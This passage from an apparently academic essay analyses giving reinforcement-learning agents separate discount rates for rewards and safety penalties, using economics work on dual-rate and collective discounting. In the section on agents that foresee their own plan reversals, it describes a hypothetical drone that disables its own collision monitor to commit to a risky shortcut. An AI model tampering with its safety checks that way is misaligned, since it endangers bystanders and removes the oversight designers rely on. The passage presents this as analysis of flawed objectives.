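A designer can avoid this by setting separate rates for different *kinds* of outcome, such as injuries and deliveries, regardless of whether they bring penalties or bonuses. Economists have a well-developed case for doing this with some goods.

### Goods that become scarcer

The main reason to discount money is that people expect to be richer later, when extra consumption will matter less to them. Economists usually express this with the Ramsey rule, which multiplies the growth rate of income by a number for how quickly extra income loses its value, then adds a rate of pure impatience. The British government's *Stern Review* of climate change (2006) uses 1.3% for growth, 1 for the multiplier and 0.1% for impatience, which gives a discount rate of 1.4% a year.

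But goods do not all become abundant together. In Greaves's example, rice is scarce now and plentiful later, while beans become plentiful only gradually. An extra sack of rice then loses more of its value by arriving late than an extra sack of beans does. Each good has its own discount rate, and the rate for "money" is an average of many of these. On this view, it would be strange if health or clean air had to be discounted at that average rate.

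Separate rates of this kind are equivalent to a single rate combined with changing prices. Suppose the discount rate on value is 4% a year and clean water becomes 2% more expensive each year relative to other goods. A hundred units of water in ten years, worth 1 each at today's price, will be worth 122. Discounting that at 4% a year gives 82. Keeping today's price and discounting the quantity of water at 1.96% a year gives the same answer, because 1.04/1.02 is 1.0196. Using 4% but ignoring the price increase would give 68.

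Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, credit this equivalence to Weikard and Zhu (2005), in *Discounting and environmental quality*. In a standard model with two goods it takes the form

r_C − r_E = (g_C − g_E)/σ

where r_C and r_E are the discount rates for ordinary consumption and for the environment, g_C and g_E are the growth rates of the two, and σ measures how easily one replaces the other. The right-hand side is also the yearly rise in the relative price of the environment. The gap between the discount rates is therefore wide when the environment lags far behind consumption or is hard to replace.

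To estimate the gap, Drupp and colleagues collected 735 pairs of income and willingness-to-pay figures from 396 studies that asked people what they would pay for services such as clean water and biodiversity. Willingness to pay rose by about 0.6% for every 1% rise in income. Together with the growth rates, this implies that the relative price of these services rises by about 1.7% a year. The experiment in *An experimental test of dual discounting for consumption and the environment* (Disque, 2026) supports a similar gap, with an environmental rate 1.55 percentage points below the consumption rate. Participants also showed strong loss aversion, which models of this kind often leave out.

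Small differences like these matter over a century. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, added an environmental good to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. They assumed that people get a tenth of their utility from it today and that it is fairly hard to replace (σ = 0.5). With a high discount rate and no price changes, the model's best policy let carbon dioxide pass 600 parts per million by 2100 and warming eventually exceed 3.5°C. With the same discount rate and a rising price for the environment, the best policy held carbon dioxide to about 450 parts per million and warming to slightly over 2°C. The price change had roughly the same effect as switching to the low discount rate that critics of the *Stern Review* objected to. When Sterner and Persson made the environmental good easier to replace (σ = 1), nearly all the effect disappeared.

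A training objective that subtracts λ times the penalty, with λ constant, rests on the opposite assumption, that the same amount of task reward can always make up for a given loss of safety. So the economists' case transfers in principle, but the effect is far too small to justify a pair of discount factors such as 0.9 and 0.99. If the relative value of safety rises by 2% a year, then for a robot that acts ten times a second it rises by a fraction of only about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per step. Safety might still become scarcer within a task, for instance as a drone's battery runs down and leaves it less power to avoid obstacles. But the extra value of caution then comes from the state of the battery, and the designer can make the penalty depend on that directly.

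### The date or the delay

For a plan made at one moment, changing prices are equivalent to separate discount rates. But a price is set for a particular date, such as 2036, while a discount factor usually depends on the delay from whenever the calculation happens, such as ten years.

Suppose that in 2026 a unit of clean water is worth 10 units of other goods and that its relative price rises by 2% a year. A project would destroy one unit of water in 2036 and produce 11 units of other goods in the same year. The water will be worth 12.2 by then, so a planner in 2026 rejects the project. If the planner tied the price to the date, the water is still worth 12.2 in 2036, and the planner still rejects it. But if the planner used two discount rates and restarts the calculation in 2036, the delay is zero, so the rates have no effect and the water is valued at 10 again. The planner then accepts the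 project, even though nothing about the water or the project has changed.

Economists can avoid the reversal by updating prices each time they repeat the calculation. An agent with two fixed discount factors and a fixed λ has no such price to update, so its plans can reverse.

There is also a practical argument for adjusting prices. Freeman and Groom (2016), in *Discounting for environmental accounts*, advised Britain's Office for National Statistics that the two methods are equivalent in theory, but that adjusting the values keeps its environmental figures consistent with its other work. Drupp et al. (2024), in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems*, propose that governments raise the value they assign to ecosystem services as societies get richer, and raise it faster if the services are declining.

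Some models give the environment a lower rate of *pure* time preference, so that its future counts for more even if its scarcity and price don't change. Tol's *On dual-rate discounting* reinterprets this as a shift in preferences, in which the planner expects to care more about the environment relative to other things over time. That expectation is coherent, but it needs a reason other than distance in time.

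### The postponement objection

Health economists have argued about separate rates for decades, largely because of an objection that Keeler and Cretin published in 1983 in *Discounting of Life-Saving and Other Nonmonetary Effects*. They argued that costs and health effects should be discounted at the same rate, because if health effects had a lower rate, delaying a program would always make it look more cost-effective.

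A programme that costs £1 million and produces 100 QALYs whenever it runs would cost £10,000 per QALY if it ran today. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is one year in full health.) With costs discounted at 3.5% a year and health at 1.5%, a year's delay reduces the cost to £966,000 in today's terms but the health effect only to 98.5 QALYs. The ratio falls to about £9,810 per QALY, an improvement of nearly 2%. With a ten-year delay it is £8,230, and with a fifty-year delay it is £3,770. Because each further year of delay improves the ratio, a planner who wants the best ratio never starts the programme.

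The objection holds only if the ability to produce the health effect does not decline too quickly. In this example, if the same money bought 3% less health each year, waiting would make the ratio worse. Many safety measures also become less effective when delayed. For example, a drone that puts off avoiding a collision will soon be unable to avoid it.

Greaves has a more fundamental reply. The argument depends on the treatment being good value today and on future patients going without it unless someone saves up for them. But people discount money because they expect the future to be richer, and a richer health service should be willing to pay more per QALY than today's, so it would fund a treatment this good anyway. The money saved by waiting would then go to treatments that are worse value.

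A made-up example shows how this removes the advantage of waiting. Suppose the health service will pay up to £20,000 per QALY today and that the limit rises by 2% a year. £1 million spent at that limit now buys 50 QALYs. If it is invested at 3.5% for ten years instead, it grows to £1.41 million, but the limit is then about £24,400, so it buys 58 QALYs. At a 1.5% discount rate, those are worth 50 today, so waiting gains nothing. If the limit stayed at £20,000, the invested money would buy 71 QALYs, worth 61 today, and Keeler and Cretin's objection would hold. A lower rate for health therefore doesn't favour waiting when it reflects a real rise in the value of health.

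The result also depends on how options are ranked. A reinforcement learning agent maximises a sum, and a health planner could do the same by valuing each QALY at £20,000 and subtracting the cost. The programme is then worth £1 million if it starts today. With the two rates, it is worth £1.016 million if it starts in seven years, and less if it starts any later. So the planner would wait seven years, which is odd but not absurd.

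What happens after those seven years depends on whether the planner ties the value of a QALY to the date or to the length of the delay. If the value really has been rising by about 2% a year, it has reached about £22,900, so waiting longer brings no further gain and the programme starts. If the planner still uses £20,000 and applies the same two rates afresh, the best starting date is again seven years away, however often the planner repeats the calculation. A drone with γ_c above γ_r can put off a safety inspection in the same way, because each step of delay shrinks the reward lost to the inspection by more than it shrinks the harm the inspection would prevent.

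### What health agencies do

Official practice differs, even within Britain, on whether to discount some benefits at a lower rate or raise their prices over time. Drupp and colleagues report that British public appraisal discounts health benefits at a rate 2 percentage points lower than other benefits, partly because people will pay more for health as their incomes rise. The British environment department used to achieve the equivalent by raising the estimated monetary value of health damage from pollution by 2% a year. The Netherlands raises the prices it assigns to all ecosystem services by 1% a year by default.

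Greaves notes that NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, once discounted future health at 1.5% and raised this to 3.5% in 2004. It still allows 1.5% in exceptional cases, where a treatment greatly improves the length and quality of life, restores people to full or nearly full health and has lasting benefits. *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate* reports that 14 appraisals from January 2007 to March 2026 mentioned the lower rate in their final guidance, and only 4 of those met the conditions. One of the main reasons for refusal was that costs and outcomes were discounted at different rates.

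NICE has also recently increased the amount it will pay for health gains, according to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes*. It left the discount rate unchanged, although the government's stated aim was to encourage drug companies to launch their medicines early in Britain.

Some researchers have gone further. The 2010 edition of the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health the world loses to each illness, stopped discounting health altogether for ethical reasons. These examples show that a lower rate for health is a respectable position among economists, though they don't settle which rate is right. Its defenders usually point to prices or to what a QALY measures, and do not rely on the sign effect.

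### Rewards and penalties that can stop separately

Another justification for two rates does not depend on scarcity or impatience. It treats each discount factor as the probability that the rewards or penalties will continue, so the factors can differ if rewards and penalties do not end together.

Some events would end both future benefits and future harms. The *Stern Review*, for example, sets its rate of pure impatience at 0.1% a year because humanity might become extinct. A risk like this lowers γ_r and γ_c by the same proportion. The two rates differ only if some events end the benefits but not the harms, or the reverse. Suppose that at each step there is a 5% chance that the customer cancels the drone's job, after which the drone earns nothing. Independently, there is a 1% chance that everyone on the ground leaves for good, after which a crash hurts nobody. The expected value of a fixed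 flight plan is then exactly the two-rate objective with γ_r = 0.95 and γ_c = 0.99. If people were more likely to leave than the customer was to cancel, γ_c would be smaller than γ_r. Which rate is smaller depends only on these probabilities, so human attitudes to losses have no effect on it.

Greaves makes a related argument about health. A future benefit may never arrive, because the hospital due to provide follow-up treatment has closed or because a better treatment has made the programme unnecessary. These possibilities justify some discounting of future health, but not the usual way of counting a premature death, which discounts each lost year of life according to when the person would have lived it. At 5% a year, a death today that takes away 60 healthy years counts as a loss of only 19. Since no later discovery can cure someone who is already dead, Greaves argues that discounting for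 uncertainty should stop at the time of death, except for the small chance of extinction. By the same reasoning, a penalty for damage that someone may later repair could have a lower discount factor than a penalty for irreversible damage.

However, the hazard argument supports two rates only for a plan that ignores what happens along the way. Suppose the drone could take a shortcut at step 10 that brings a reward of 10 and a risk to people that counts as 8. At the start, the reward is worth 6.0, because there is a 60% chance that the job will still exist, and the penalty is worth 7.2, so a fixed plan should leave the shortcut out. If the drone reaches step 10 and can see that the job is still on and the people are still there, it should take the shortcut, because the reward is now worth 10 and the penalty 8. The best plan at the start was already to take the shortcut if the job was still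 on, so this is not a reversal.

If the drone can't see whether the job is on, it learns nothing new by reaching step 10. The chance that the job is on is still 60%, so the reward is still worth 6.0 and the drone should still decline the shortcut. An agent that restarts its two discount factors at step 10 would count the reward as 10 and take the shortcut, as if it had just learned that the job was on.

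In both cases the designer does better to represent the events themselves. Greaves likewise says that for health programmes, an explicit model of what might go wrong is more accurate in principle, and that once it is in place, the uncertainty gives no further reason to discount. She still defends a discount rate as a practical shortcut for risks that are similar across cases, because analysts rarely build the full model and would do so inconsistently if they tried. She recommends directly modelling risks peculiar to one case. The cancelled job is such a risk, and a simulator can include it as an event that switches off the reward, with one discount factor for everything else.

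## How two discount rates make an agent reverse its plans

Suppose a delivery drone can save time by flying low over a crowded square. The shortcut brings a reward of 1.2 and a penalty of 1 at the same step, with penalty weight λ = 1. With γ_r = 0.9 and γ_c = 0.99, a drone t steps from the square values the shortcut at 1.2 × 0.9^t − 0.99^t. The middle column of the table shows how this value changes as the drone approaches. The last column shows the value for a drone with the two discount factors swapped and a reward of only 0.8 for the same penalty.

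| Steps until the shortcut | Reward 1.2, γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99 | Reward 0.8, γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.49 | 0.37 |
| 5 | −0.24 | 0.17 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

Both drones reverse their plans as they approach the shortcut, even though they learn nothing new on the way. The drone with γ_c = 0.99 refuses the shortcut when it is two or more steps away but accepts it when it is one step away or already there. The drone with γ_c = 0.9 plans the violation from three or more steps away but backs out when it gets close.

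The drone reverses its choice at the point where the discounted reward equals the discounted penalty. For a reward r and a penalty c, that point is ln(r/λc)/ln(γ_c/γ_r) steps ahead, which is 1.9 steps for one drone and 2.3 for the other. If the formula gives a negative number, the drone never reverses. So when γ_c is above γ_r, the drone reverses only on deals whose reward exceeds the weighted penalty λc, and it goes from refusing to accepting. When γ_c is below γ_r, it reverses only on deals whose reward is less than λc, and it goes from accepting to refusing.

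At the square there is no delay, so both drones decide by λ alone, as a drone with a single discount factor would. If λ is right, that last-minute decision is also right, and the damage comes from what the drone does beforehand. A drone that sets out for the square and then turns back has wasted the trip. It is worse if the drone can't turn back. If it needs three steps to brake, it has to decide three steps ahead, and the drone with γ_c = 0.9 will then fly over the crowd for a reward of 0.8, which is a bad trade under λ.

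### Agents that expect to change their minds

How an agent responds to a coming reversal depends on whether it foresees the change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, distinguish three kinds of agent with an example about a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1 now, exercising gives −16 at the next step, and the benefit of 30 comes one step after that. The agent discounts hyperbolically, multiplying a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, which is worse than going home.

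A *naïve* agent joins, intending to exercise, but then goes home. A *resolute* agent joins and exercises because that was the best plan at the start. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it would not exercise, so it never joins. Skalse and Abate prove that with one constant discount factor, all three kinds of agent are optimal. They also repeat a result, which goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, that if one curve discounts everything, only a constant discount factor rules out reversals.

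The same distinction applies to the drones. Ten steps from the square, a sophisticated drone with γ_c = 0.99 prefers to stay out but correctly predicts that it will go in. It would immediately give up as much as 0.49 units of reward to prevent this, perhaps by switching on a software barrier around the square that it can't switch off again. A sophisticated drone with γ_c = 0.9 prefers to cross but correctly predicts that it will back out. It would give up 0.37 units to make backing out impossible. The obvious ways are to disable its own collision monitor or pick up too much speed to stop.

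Both drones prevent themselves from later making the choice that is best under λ. But the barrier only slightly reduces reward, while a disabled monitor could lead to accidents unrelated to the square. Setting γ_c below γ_r is therefore the more dangerous option if the agent has this kind of foresight. The training algorithm determines which of the three kinds a trained agent resembles.

### The Procrastinator's Peril

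A naïve agent does much worse when the same temptation returns at every step. Pitis illustrates this in his 2023 paper with an example called the "Procrastinator's Peril". At each step, an agent either works or plays. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so future play is worth little today. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway, so the timing of the work matters less. The agent adds the two discounted sums.

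| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play exactly once. Playing now gains 0.5 and gives up 0.3 of work. Playing at the next step gains only 0.25 and gives up 0.27, in present value. So the agent plays now and plans to work from the next step on. But at the next step it makes the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

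The same numbers also describe a drone that chooses at every step between a safe route and a shortcut that earns an extra 0.5 and brings a penalty of 0.3, with γ_r = 0.5 and γ_c = 0.9. This change of setting lowers the value of every plan by 3 and changes nothing else. Never taking the shortcut is worth 0, taking it once is worth 0.20, taking it twice is worth 0.18, and taking it at every step is worth −2.00. At each step the drone therefore takes the shortcut, planning to take it only once, and so ends up taking it every time. Here γ_c is higher than γ_r, as is usual in practice, so looking further ahead for penalties than for rewards does not prevent the reversal.

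Foresight does not help much either. Suppose the job is long but has a known last step. At that step the shortcut gains 0.5 and loses 0.3, so the drone will take it. One step earlier, the drone predicts that its present choice won't affect the last one, so it compares 0.5 with 0.3 again and takes the shortcut. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step. A sophisticated drone therefore behaves like a naïve one, except that it would give up nearly 2.2 units for a device that forced it to fly safely from the next step on.

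Swapping the numbers produces the opposite result. With γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.5, a reward of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.5, the best plan is to fly safely now and take the shortcut at every later step. A naïve drone keeps postponing the shortcut, so it never commits a violation. It behaves well only because it fails to carry out its own plan, and it will start taking the shortcut if the designer makes it better at following through.

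### Why the two discount factors have to match

The trouble might seem to come from adding the two sums, in which case some cleverer way of combining rewards and penalties would avoid it. Pitis proves that no combination works if it meets four conditions:

- *Expected utility.* The agent ranks all its options without contradiction, including gambles between them, and values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes.
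- *Time consistency.* The agent's ranking of what to do from the next step onward is the same before and after it takes the present step.
- *Pareto indifference.* If two plans are equally good for every separate objective, they are equally good overall.
- *Technical conditions.* The method has to work for any set of objectives, and each objective must be able to affect the result.

The argument relies mainly on two older results. In one, the economist John Harsanyi showed that expected utility and Pareto indifference together require the overall value to be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every situation. So V = w_r·V_r + w_c·V_c, where V_c is the value for safety and is higher when penalties are lower.

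The other result follows from time consistency, which means that the agent ranks the possible continuations the same way today as it will tomorrow. Two expected-utility scales that give the same ranking of all options can differ only by an added constant and a multiplier. Today's overall value is therefore a reward for the present step plus some factor γ_Σ times tomorrow's overall value.

Suppose two flight plans begin with the same step, carry the same penalties throughout, and differ only in later rewards. If their V_r differs by D at the next step, then their values today differ by w_r·γ_r·D under the weighted sum and by γ_Σ·w_r·D under the rule about time. Both can be right only if γ_r = γ_Σ. The same argument for two plans that differ only in later penalties gives γ_c = γ_Σ, so the two discount factors must be equal. Most of the full proof is devoted to showing that such pairs of plans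 exist, which Pitis does by choosing at random between policies in the right proportions.

Under the theorem, a discount factor can vary with the state and the action, so a designer can discount more steeply in some situations than in others. But the discount factor for penalties must vary in exactly the same way as the one for rewards.

### Which condition to give up

Pitis notes that two items on this list, time consistency and the rule for gambles, have been debated. The rule for gambles includes independence, which requires that if the agent prefers one plan to another, it must still prefer the first when both come with the same chance of some third outcome. Many people violate this by giving extra weight to certainty, and a designer might defend doing the same where lives are at stake. The rule also includes continuity, which requires that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is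 always worth taking for a better one. A designer who thinks no delivery reward justifies any extra risk to bystanders rejects continuity. The theorem does not apply to such a designer, but the two-rate objective does not fit their view either, because it lets a large enough reward offset any penalty.

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. This weakness matters when an agent acts for several people with different beliefs, but much less when one designer writes both halves of an objective.

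Pitis also mentions a simpler solution, which is to find a discount factor that is right for everybody and apply it to every objective. For a household robot that serves a patient wife and an impatient husband, that means overruling at least one of them. But a designer can choose one rate for task rewards and safety penalties without overruling anyone, unless the two represent different people, such as a customer and the bystanders.

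The assumption that Pitis himself drops, which his earlier paper calls Markov preference, is not on the list. Under this assumption, the agent's ranking of future plans does not depend on how it reached its present state. Economists had already found the consequences of dropping it.

### What economists found first

The problem dates from the 1960s, when Stephen Marglin and Martin Feldstein tried to derive one discount rate for a society whose members had different ones. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) explain the difficulty with a couple, Constantine and Patience, who consume everything jointly and maximise the sum of their utilities. Constantine's discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, and each of them alone would be consistent over time. Ten units of utility today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple, while 15 units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) =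 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options move back a day, the 10 units are worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 units are worth 15 × (0.5² + 0.8²) = 13.35, so they plan to wait.

With many people in the group, the sum begins to resemble the discounting of a single impatient person. If discount factors γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^t is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbola that psychologists fit to human choices. The abstract of Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Time Preferences* extends the conclusion to one decision-maker with several "personalities". A drone with separate discount factors for rewards and penalties is a decision-maker of that kind.

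Jackson and Yariv prove that any method of combining different discount factors is time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and does not follow just one member of the group. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) surveys this literature and describes a similar theorem by Stéphane Zuber for people who each consume separately. For a training objective, following one member would mean ignoring either the rewards or the penalties.

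Millner and Heal (2018) argue in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that this theorem contains a hidden assumption. They distinguish three properties, any two of which imply the third. *Time consistency* has the same meaning as before. *Time invariance* means that the agent ranks future plans the same way whatever the date. *Stationarity* means that, on any one date, delaying two plans by the same amount does not change which is better.

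An objective with two discount rates is not stationary, as we saw in the example of the drones at the square, so it cannot be both time-consistent and time-invariant. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance and concluded that inconsistency was unavoidable. A planner can stay time-consistent by giving up time invariance.

Millner and Heal raise the same objection to a laboratory experiment by Jackson and Yariv, in which participants chose payments on behalf of groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants were more impatient about immediate payments than about later ones, and fewer than 2% appeared time-consistent. But each participant made only one-off choices, and the experimenters would have had to ask again later to find out whether people reverse their plans. The results show that people's choices for groups are not stationary, which we should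 expect from anyone who tries to respect different discount rates.

### Weights that change with time

To stay time-consistent, Millner and Heal's planner multiplies the weight of each person's utility by that person's discount factor at every step. Pitis arrived at the same rule five years later for AI agents, in a more general setting. At each step the weight of objective i changes by

w_i → w_i × γ_i/γ_Σ

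where γ_Σ is the discount factor of the combined objective. The theory does not determine γ_Σ. Any value gives the same behaviour, because γ_Σ scales all the weights equally and then cancels when the agent discounts the total.

In the shortcut example, both weights start at 1. If γ_Σ is 0.9, then after one step the reward weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the penalty weight is still 1. The shortcut's weighted reward is now 0.28 and its weighted penalty is 0.30, so the drone refuses it. The weighted reward keeps shrinking, so the drone never takes the shortcut again. It has become resolute, meaning that it carries out whatever plan was best at the first step.

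The reward for the same action in the same state now differs from one step to the next, so it is no longer Markovian, meaning that it no longer depends only on the current state and action. This is the sense of "non-Markovian rewards" in the title of Pitis's paper. The agent doesn't have to store its whole history, because the designer can add one number per objective to the state and update it at each step. If the discount factors are constant, the agent only needs to track how many steps have passed, since the weights depend on nothing else.

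In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) build on Pitis's work and study how much a clock helps. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate once, at a cost of $1 million each, and earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice, whose discount factor is 2/3, would renovate at once, while Bob, whose discount factor is 1/3, would never renovate.

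| Plan | Combined value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Renovate now | 13.00 |
| Never renovate | 13.50 |
| Wait one year | 14.00 |
| Wait two years | 14.11 |
| Wait three years | 14.00 |

A manager who keeps track of time waits exactly two years before renovating. A manager who recalculates each year always plans to renovate in two years, and so never does. A manager with no memory could renovate with probability 1/4 each year, which is worth 13.67 on average, well below the value of the best plan.

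Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best memoryless policy, which has no step counter, is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large problem. With a counter, they can find the best policy in time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, provided that the discount factors are not too close together. When they are close, the counter has to run for longer. For one family of problems, it ran for 762 steps when the discount factors were about 0.526 and 0.524, and the limit rose to 120,324 when they were closer still.

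### The price of consistency

Giving the drone a clock stops the reversals, but it makes the value of safety depend on how long the drone has been running. The table shows the ratio of a penalty's weight to a reward's weight at the same moment, compared with the same ratio at the first step.

| Steps since the start | γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.7 | γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
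| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | practically 0 | about 13,800 | 1.7 |

With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.7, time consistency makes the drone far more dangerous. If a collision at the start is as bad as losing 20 units of service, the consistent drone treats a collision 20 steps later as only as bad as losing 0.02 units. This weight applies even when step 20 has arrived and the obstacle is directly in front of it, so the drone has no reason to swerve if it would lose more than 0.02 units of service by doing so. A drone that reversed its plans would still swerve, because it would apply the full penalty weight to anything close.

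With γ_r = 0.9 and γ_c = 0.99, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward instead. At the first step, a reward of 1.2 is enough to justify a penalty of 1 that is sure to occur. After 100 steps, the same reward does not justify even a 1-in-10,000 chance of that penalty, so the drone may well do nothing useful. Bringing the discount factors closer together only delays this. With γ_r = 0.99 and γ_c = 0.995, the weight of a penalty relative to a reward rises by about two thirds after 100 steps and reaches about 154 times its starting value after 1,000.

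In all these models, the objective with the higher discount factor eventually dominates. Heal and Millner (2013) show in *Discounting under Disagreement* that the discount rate of a group that shares a resource approaches the rate of its most patient member over time. The long-run plans that Bahmani and colleagues compute follow the most patient person, and the others' preferences only break ties. Pakhnin describes an extreme version in which people consume separately and everyone except the most patient person eventually consumes almost nothing. These outcomes are all efficient when judged from the first day.

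### Who should decide later trade-offs

If an agent is time-consistent, its preferences at the first step determine every later decision. Economists call this a *first-period dictatorship*. Pitis considers this a strong argument against using time consistency to set long-run policy, because preferences change and people should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes.

Millner and Heal think the plausibility of time invariance depends on who is affected. In one example, twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a time-invariant planner sees their unequal savings and takes money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would consider that unfair, since Ada has already had her share. In the other example, a country finds oil that will last for generations, and the people alive at each time decide how much to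 extract. Time invariance is more plausible there as a description of what will happen, because each generation makes the decision again with its own preferences.

Safety penalties are closer to the oil field case. The pedestrian whom a drone endangers at step 200 is usually not the one it protected at step 1, and has had no earlier benefit that would justify less protection now. It would also be hard to justify giving a collision less weight because the drone has been flying for a while. So there is a good case for both a constant penalty weight (time invariance) and an agent that does not abandon its plans or try to bind its later choices (time consistency). By Millner and Heal's result, a designer who wants both needs a single discount factor.

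Pitis proposes two compromises for those who keep separate rates. In *N-step commitment*, the agent resets its weights to their starting values every N steps. Judged from the first step, this loses very little. In the Procrastinator's Peril, playing once and then working for 30 steps is better than working forever, whatever happens afterwards. But the agent plays again after each reset, so a drone that resets every morning would take the dangerous shortcut once a day.

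*Historical discounting* makes the change gradual. At each step the agent updates its weights as usual, then moves them partway back towards their starting values, or towards people's current preferences if those have changed. A number η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old weights it keeps. With η = 1 the agent sticks to the plan it made at the first step, and with η = 0 it plans afresh at every step.

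To test this, Pitis changes the example so that over the first ten steps the agent gradually stops wanting constant play and comes to value occasional play instead. These are some of the results, with the value of each outcome by the standards of the first step:

| η | What the agent does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 steps | 2.932 |
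| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the first step gets 97% of its best possible value, and later preferences still take over eventually. This small numerical example involves no learning, so it shows that the compromise is possible but provides little evidence about how a trained agent would behave.

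Historical discounting also limits how far the penalty weight can drift. With γ_r = 0.99, γ_c = 0.7 and η = 0.9, the relative weight of a penalty falls to about 0.27 of its starting value and stays there if γ_Σ is 0.99. That is much better than falling almost to zero, but the drone still treats a collision as only about a quarter as bad as its designer intended.

The choice of γ_Σ now matters, because the agent mixes the updated weights with fixed ones. With γ_r = 0.9, γ_c = 0.99 and η = 0.9, the relative weight of a penalty settles at 1.8 times its starting value if γ_Σ is 0.99, but at 10 times if γ_Σ is 0.9. With η = 0.98 and γ_Σ = 0.9, it grows without limit. Pitis suggests that γ_Σ could be the highest of the separate discount factors, which is the safer choice in these examples. He leaves open how to choose γ_Σ in general and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to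 work.

Another compromise removes the second rate altogether. Pakhnin reports a 2018 result by Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke, who argue that the usual Pareto condition is too strong because it covers only the preferences of people alive today. They require the planner to follow a unanimous preference only when every future generation shares it too. The planner can then use one constant discount factor, as long as it is higher than the most patient person's.

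In the drone example, each step counts as a generation. Suppose an agent with γ_r = 0.9 calculates its discounted sum of future rewards at every step. Adding up those sums with suitable positive weights gives the same total as discounting rewards at 0.995. The same is true of penalties with γ_c = 0.99. So a designer who starts with 0.9 and 0.99, and wants to give weight to the sums from every later step, can replace both with 0.995. The drone then keeps to its plans and the penalty weight stays at λ, but the effective horizon for rewards grows from 10 steps to 200, which makes learning harder.

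## What training algorithms do with two discount rates

Two standard ways of training an agent on the same two-rate objective can produce opposite behaviour. Both use a *critic*, the part of a learning system that estimates future reward or penalty from a given state and action.

### One objective, two results

In the Procrastinator's Peril, play earns 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the agent has no step counter, so its policy is just the probability p of playing at each step. The discounted rewards add up to p for play and 3(1 − p) for work, so the objective is 3 − 2p. An agent that starts at p = 0.5 has a value of 2.

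One kind of learner has two critics, one for play and one for work. At each step it adds their estimates for each action and makes the action with the higher total more likely. Playing at a given step raises the play estimate by 0.5 and lowers the work estimate by 0.3, and the future is the same either way, so the total for playing is always 0.2 higher. The learner therefore moves towards p = 1, and its value falls from 2 to 1, the worst result available.

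Another kind of learner follows the exact gradient of the objective. It calculates how the value at the first step would change if p changed slightly, and moves p in the direction that raises the value. A higher p means more play at every step, and the objective discounts all of those changes from the start:

| Step | Play gained | Work lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | +0.200 |
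| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 | −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 | −0.118 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.219 | −0.156 |
| All steps | 1.000 | 3.000 | −2.000 |

This learner moves towards p = 0, and its value rises from 2 to 3.

The two learners differ only in how they weight the steps. The exact gradient multiplies the play estimate at step t by 0.5^t and the work estimate by 0.9^t. The two-critic learner gives both a weight of 1, so it compares 0.5 with 0.3 at every step. Multiplying both estimates by one shared factor, such as 0.9^t, would not help, because the play estimate would still be larger at every step.

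A step counter doesn't help the two-critic learner either. The learner still plays at every step, while the exact gradient uses the counter to find the best plan, which is to play once and then work, for a value of 3.20. The two-critic learner becomes a sophisticated agent because its critics estimate what the current policy will do later, and it picks the best present action given those estimates. The exact gradient instead produces an agent that is as resolute as its memory allows.

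Which learner is safer depends on the rewards, penalties and discount factors. If the drone's shortcut brings a reward of 0.3 with γ_r = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5 with γ_c = 0.5, the two-critic learner compares 0.3 with 0.5 and never takes the shortcut. The exact-gradient learner compares 0.3/0.1 = 3 with 0.5/0.5 = 1 and learns to take it at every step, because this dangerous policy is optimal under the objective.

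### The weight that common software leaves out

Most of the widely used methods that adjust a policy directly leave out the weights that the exact gradient needs. For a single discount factor, the exact gradient is the expected value of

Σ γ^t ψ(s_t, a_t) Q(s_t, a_t)

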